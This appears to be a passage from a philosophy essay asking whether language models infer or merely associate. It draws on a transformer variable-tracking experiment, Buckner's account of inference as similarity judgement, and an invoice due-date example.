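An experiment by Wu and colleagues (2025), which Millière and Buckner describe, shows the difference between association and inference in a network. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to find the value of a variable in short programs. A simple program might set x to 7, y to x, and z to y, then ask for z. Early in training, the network relied on shallow shortcuts tied to particular contents. Later it developed a general procedure that used its internal vectors as a kind of memory and followed the chain from one variable to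 the next, whatever their names or values. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the network's activity.

This network's weights stayed fixed after training, and its developers could have removed the procedure by training it on different programs. Its steps would therefore look associative by Gottlieb and colleagues' test, if they counted as mental at all. But the network follows a chain of variables regardless of their contents, which a learned link between particular contents can't do. So the test can misclassify a step that follows a general procedure, at least in an artificial case. One such case doesn't refute Gottlieb and colleagues, who claim only that a step which passes their test is *probably* an association.

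It is less clear how far this carries over to models that learn from ordinary text. Millière and Buckner report evidence that such models can develop a general procedure for syllogisms, but that world knowledge sometimes overrides it. Gottlieb and colleagues cite other work suggesting that transformers don't represent variables as such, and the philosopher Colin Klein's argument that models represent the structure of sentences without having structured representations. On accounts like Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's, inference requires structured representations. Wu and colleagues' result is evidence against a general claim that transformers can't handle variables, though Millière and Buckner leave open whether the procedure meets Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's full conditions.

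Reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers raises the same issue for the invoice. Gottlieb and colleagues discuss only training on human ratings, but they would presumably call this counterconditioning too, since a low reward discourages whatever produced the wrong date. The comparison is strained, because a shock collar teaches a dog to avoid one particular thing, whereas rewarding correct dates over thousands of different invoices favours any method of getting from the terms to the right date, rather than a particular date. Counting the days would earn the reward, but so would relying on a large enough collection of remembered cases.

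The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Associationist Theories of Thought* points out that bare associationism, psychology's simplest notion of association, has no place for reinforcement, and that theorists have long had trouble reconciling it with learning from consequences such as rewards.

### Inference as a refined form of association

In a 2019 paper on the minimum requirements for inference, Buckner denies that association and inference are mutually exclusive. He wants an account that covers animals and small children, and proposes that inference at its simplest is a judgement of similarity built up from associations.

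His example is a group of lions in a game reserve. Lions don't usually hunt giraffes, which can kick them to death, but these lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick. A lioness sees much the same animal in both places, but treats it as dangerous on firm ground and as prey in the riverbed. She judges that her present situation resembles earlier ones, without applying a rule of logic. If last night's storm left the sand slightly too thin to trap the giraffe, she will make a bad inference and get kicked.

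"30 days" in an invoice is a similar cue. It means 2 April if the supplier counts from the invoice date and 4 April if the supplier counts from receipt. On Buckner's view, a model that reads the term correctly in both cases, and in cases unlike those in its training text, could be inferring even if it learned only associations. Millière and Buckner, who apply this view to language models, say that to count as inferences, a model's steps would have to follow general procedures that respond to structure, not just repeat memorised input-output pairs. Buckner's own account is mainly about choosing what to do, so it would have to be extended to cover a conclusion about a date, which he thinks is possible.

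In *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*, Laukaityte and Colombo also reject a sharp division. They describe a continuum from merely causal transitions to conscious reasoning in words, and they count a transition as an inference if it can be assessed as rational or irrational given the information that matters to the organism. In a comment on their post, Paul Bello objected that conscious reasoners manipulate premises, whereas the conclusions of automatic processes just come to mind, and that a difference in what a system can do may not be a matter of degree. His objection resembles Boghossian's reason for setting automatic processes aside.

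Gottlieb and colleagues accept that the line between association and inference may not be perfectly sharp. They say this doesn't matter as long as every actual way of directly changing a model is a form of extinction or counterconditioning. That answers the worry about borderline cases, but not Buckner's objection. If some associations are inferences, showing that a model's steps are associations doesn't show that they aren't inferences.

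If the dichotomy holds, however, and Gottlieb and colleagues are right about models, "therefore" names a relation of support that the process producing the word doesn't respond to as such. The invoice's date and term would still make payment due on 2 April, and a model might reach that date every time, since most people who write about invoices count the days correctly. But its step would depend on the links it had learned, not on whether the premises support the date. If its training text had regularly put 5 April after the same two sentences, it would have written "Therefore" and given 5 April just as readily. A user who trusted the word without counting the days would be trusting the writers of the training text to have counted correctly.
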